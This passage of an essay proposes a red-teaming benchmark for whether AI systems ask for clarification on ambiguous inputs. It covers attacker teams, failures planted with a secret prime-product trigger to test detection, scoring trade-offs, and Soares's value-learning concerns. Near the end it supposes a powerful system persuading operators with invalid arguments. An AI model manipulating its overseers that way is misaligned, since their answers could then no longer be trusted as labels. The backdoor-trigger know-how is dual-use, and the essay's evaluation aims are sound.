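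The organisers should also withhold some types of attack. Pu and colleagues found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could be particularly hard for agents, which often made confident but wrong assumptions. Deleting the detail sometimes made the gap easier to notice. A designer who prepared only for deletions could therefore overestimate how well the system handles vague phrases. Once the organisers publish the withheld rules and attacks, they need new ones for the next round.

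### Testing the attackers

When attackers find no commitments, the organisers need to know whether the attackers would have found one if it existed. To test this, the organisers could secretly alter some copies of a system so that those copies stop asking about one kind of ambiguous input, such as disguised tanks photographed from above. They could then count how many of these planted failures each team finds within its budget.

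The benchmark needs a separate track for inputs that teams can describe but nobody can produce, because the organisers can't test a system on them. For example, a team might report that a classifier stops asking when a picture contains the prime factors of a certain number that nobody can factor. This would be an important discovery if true, but including it in the main score would mix observed failures with predictions.

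The organisers could check some of these predictions by planting a failure whose trigger only they know. They would multiply two large primes, publish only the product, and make the failure occur when the primes appear in the input. The attackers couldn't produce the trigger, but the organisers could use it to test any description a team submitted. They should also plant harmless code that looks like a trigger, so that teams can't score well by reporting everything suspicious. This would measure how well people find planted triggers by reading a model, but not how often such triggers arise naturally.

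### A scorecard for two systems

Suppose the organisers test two systems on 10,000 clear inputs, and attackers target each system with 150 inputs that judges confirm are ambiguous. System A asks for clarification on 4% of the clear inputs and commits on three of the attacks. System B asks on 20% and commits on none. For simplicity, assume that both systems label every clear input correctly when they don't ask.

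| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Needless questions | 400 | 2,000 |
| Coverage | 96% | 80% |
| Commitments on attacks | 3 of 150 | 0 of 150 |

Either system can come first, depending on the rule:

| Ranking rule | System A | System B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest commitments | 3 | 0 | B |
| Share of all 10,150 inputs handled correctly | 96.0% | 80.3% | A |
| Fewest commitments, with questions on at most 5% of clear inputs | 3 | excluded | A |
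| Fewest commitments, with questions on at most 20% of clear inputs | 3 | 0 | B |
| Lowest cost, if a commitment is as bad as 100 needless questions | 700 | 2,000 | A |
| Lowest cost, if a commitment is as bad as 1,000 needless questions | 3,400 | 2,000 | B |

The share of inputs handled correctly is a bad measure for this purpose because the clear inputs outnumber the attacks by 67 to 1. A system that committed on all 150 attacks but asked about only 4% of clear inputs would score 94.6% and beat B.

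Assigning a penalty to each error makes the choice between A and B explicit. If one commitment is as bad as c needless questions, A's total penalty is 400 + 3c and B's is 2,000, so B is better when c is above about 533. But this counts each of the three successful attacks only once, and an attacker who knew about them would use nothing else. If he sent 150 inputs of those kinds and A committed on all of them, A's penalty would be 400 + 150c, and B would be better whenever c was above about 11.

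A benchmark should probably set a limit on needless questions that suits the intended use, exclude systems that exceed it, and rank the rest by commitments. B's 2,000 needless questions might be acceptable for weapons, but hardly anyone would accept them for sorting holiday photographs. Evaluators should set the limit before they see the results, since anyone who set it afterwards could choose which system wins.

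The scorecard also gives stronger evidence against A than for B. A's three commitments prove that it has weaknesses. B committed on none of its 150 attacks, but a system that commits on 1% of similar attacks would have a 22% chance of doing the same, and the attackers might have been worse at attacking B. The organisers should therefore publish how many planted failures the attackers found in each system.

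It would also help to adjust A until it asked about 20% of clear inputs, then attack it again. If A then committed on none of the attack inputs, the original difference would have come from the designers' choice of threshold, and A might be the better choice because it could also run at higher coverage.

### Wind, elevation and brains

Soares describes a difficulty that could undermine the whole project. A system's questions may all concern real gaps in its training data, but the system may be unable to tell which question matters, even if that is obvious to people. He imagines a system that is learning what people value and spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. By the time it asks whether the happy human-shaped things need to have brains, the programmers have long since lost interest.

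A benchmark avoids the problem by fixing a list of rules. If no rule on the list mentions the wind, a question about a breeze counts as unnecessary. But then the organisers have decided which ambiguities matter, and the deployed system won't have their list.

Lee and colleagues suggest a partial solution, which is to give the system unlabelled examples of the inputs it will receive and treat two rules as equivalent if they agree on all of those examples. With 20 examples and two labels, the infinitely many possible rules fall into at most 2²⁰, or about a million, groups. If every human-shaped thing in the examples has a brain, the system doesn't need to ask about brains. This works well when the examples represent what the system will receive later, but much less well against an attacker, who can look for an input that the examples don't cover.

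Another reply is to use what the system knows about people. Soares thought that a sufficiently detailed model of humans might already contain the information that people care more about brains than breezes, and that the difficulty would be getting the system to use that information correctly. This reply seems stronger now than in 2015, because a language model can usually explain why brains matter. But an attacker would then target the model's judgment about which questions matter, by looking for an important question that it dismisses as trivial.

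Soares also suggests studying how people learn concepts from a few examples, as Tenenbaum and colleagues have done. A child who sees three horses, and hears each called "horse", concludes that the word means all horses. It could also mean all animals, or all horses except Clydesdales. But if 1 animal in 100 were a horse, three random animals would all be horses one time in a million, so "all animals" is a poor explanation for the examples. "All horses except Clydesdales" explains them well but is a strange thing to have a word for. A system could rank its questions in the same way and ignore rules that are very unlikely to be what anyone meant, but it would still be vulnerable wherever the operators meant something unusual.

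The benchmark could test this ranking directly. Suppose the training data leave 50 features unsettled, a panel has agreed in advance that three of them matter, and the system may ask about only five. A system that chose at random would have a 28% chance of asking about at least one of the three, and about a 1 in 2,000 chance of asking about all of them. A system that regularly found all three would have solved a small version of Soares's problem. The benchmark would use the panel's choices only for scoring, so the system would have to work out for itself which features matter.

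### Can a short list of rules stand for human values?

The hull and paint of a tank are much simpler than the things people value. A system might learn to notice conflicts between visible features and still fail to notice when two moral principles conflict. In that case, a high score on tanks would be very weak evidence of how well the system would handle the animatronics.

A low score would still be informative. If a system can't tell that hull and paint are no longer correlated when it has only a few rules to consider, there is little reason to trust it on questions where nobody can list the rules. The benchmark could therefore rule out some methods, even if it couldn't show that the remaining ones were good enough.

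The rules can also come from realistic tasks. Lee and colleagues mention chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain to treat it. A classifier can learn to recognise the drain, and then miss untreated patients. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect eye disease, varying only the random starting point of their final training. The models' performance varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data than on the standard test.

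Forecasts can be ambiguous in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues use a simple model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days for which a person stays infectious. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of

β − 1/D,

so the data reveal only this difference. For example, β = 0.5 with D = 4 and β = 0.3 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.25 per day. But in the first case about 15% of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second about 53%. A forecaster who has only the early data should ask how long people stay infectious before planning hospital beds. The organisers could generate many cases like this and know exactly which questions the data leave open.

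If the same methods did well on tanks, X-rays and epidemics, we would have more reason to expect them to work elsewhere. But if the ranking of methods changed with every dataset, it would not be a sound basis for predicting how a system would handle values.

Even a varied list contains only rules that somebody thought of. Soares describes an evolutionary algorithm that Bird and Layzell used to design an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines. A simulation built from the features people considered relevant would have left this possibility out. Letting attackers propose rules would help, but they would overlook some too.

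The benchmark also assumes that asking is always a safe response to ambiguity. This seems right for tanks, because the organisers choose the true rule before a run begins and a question about paint doesn't change it. It may be wrong for some questions about what people value, and more datasets wouldn't fix that. Soares points out that any question a system asks its operators will affect them in some way. If a powerful system searches for very persuasive moral arguments and asks people whether each one is valid, an argument may persuade them even if it is invalid, and their answer would then be useless as a label.
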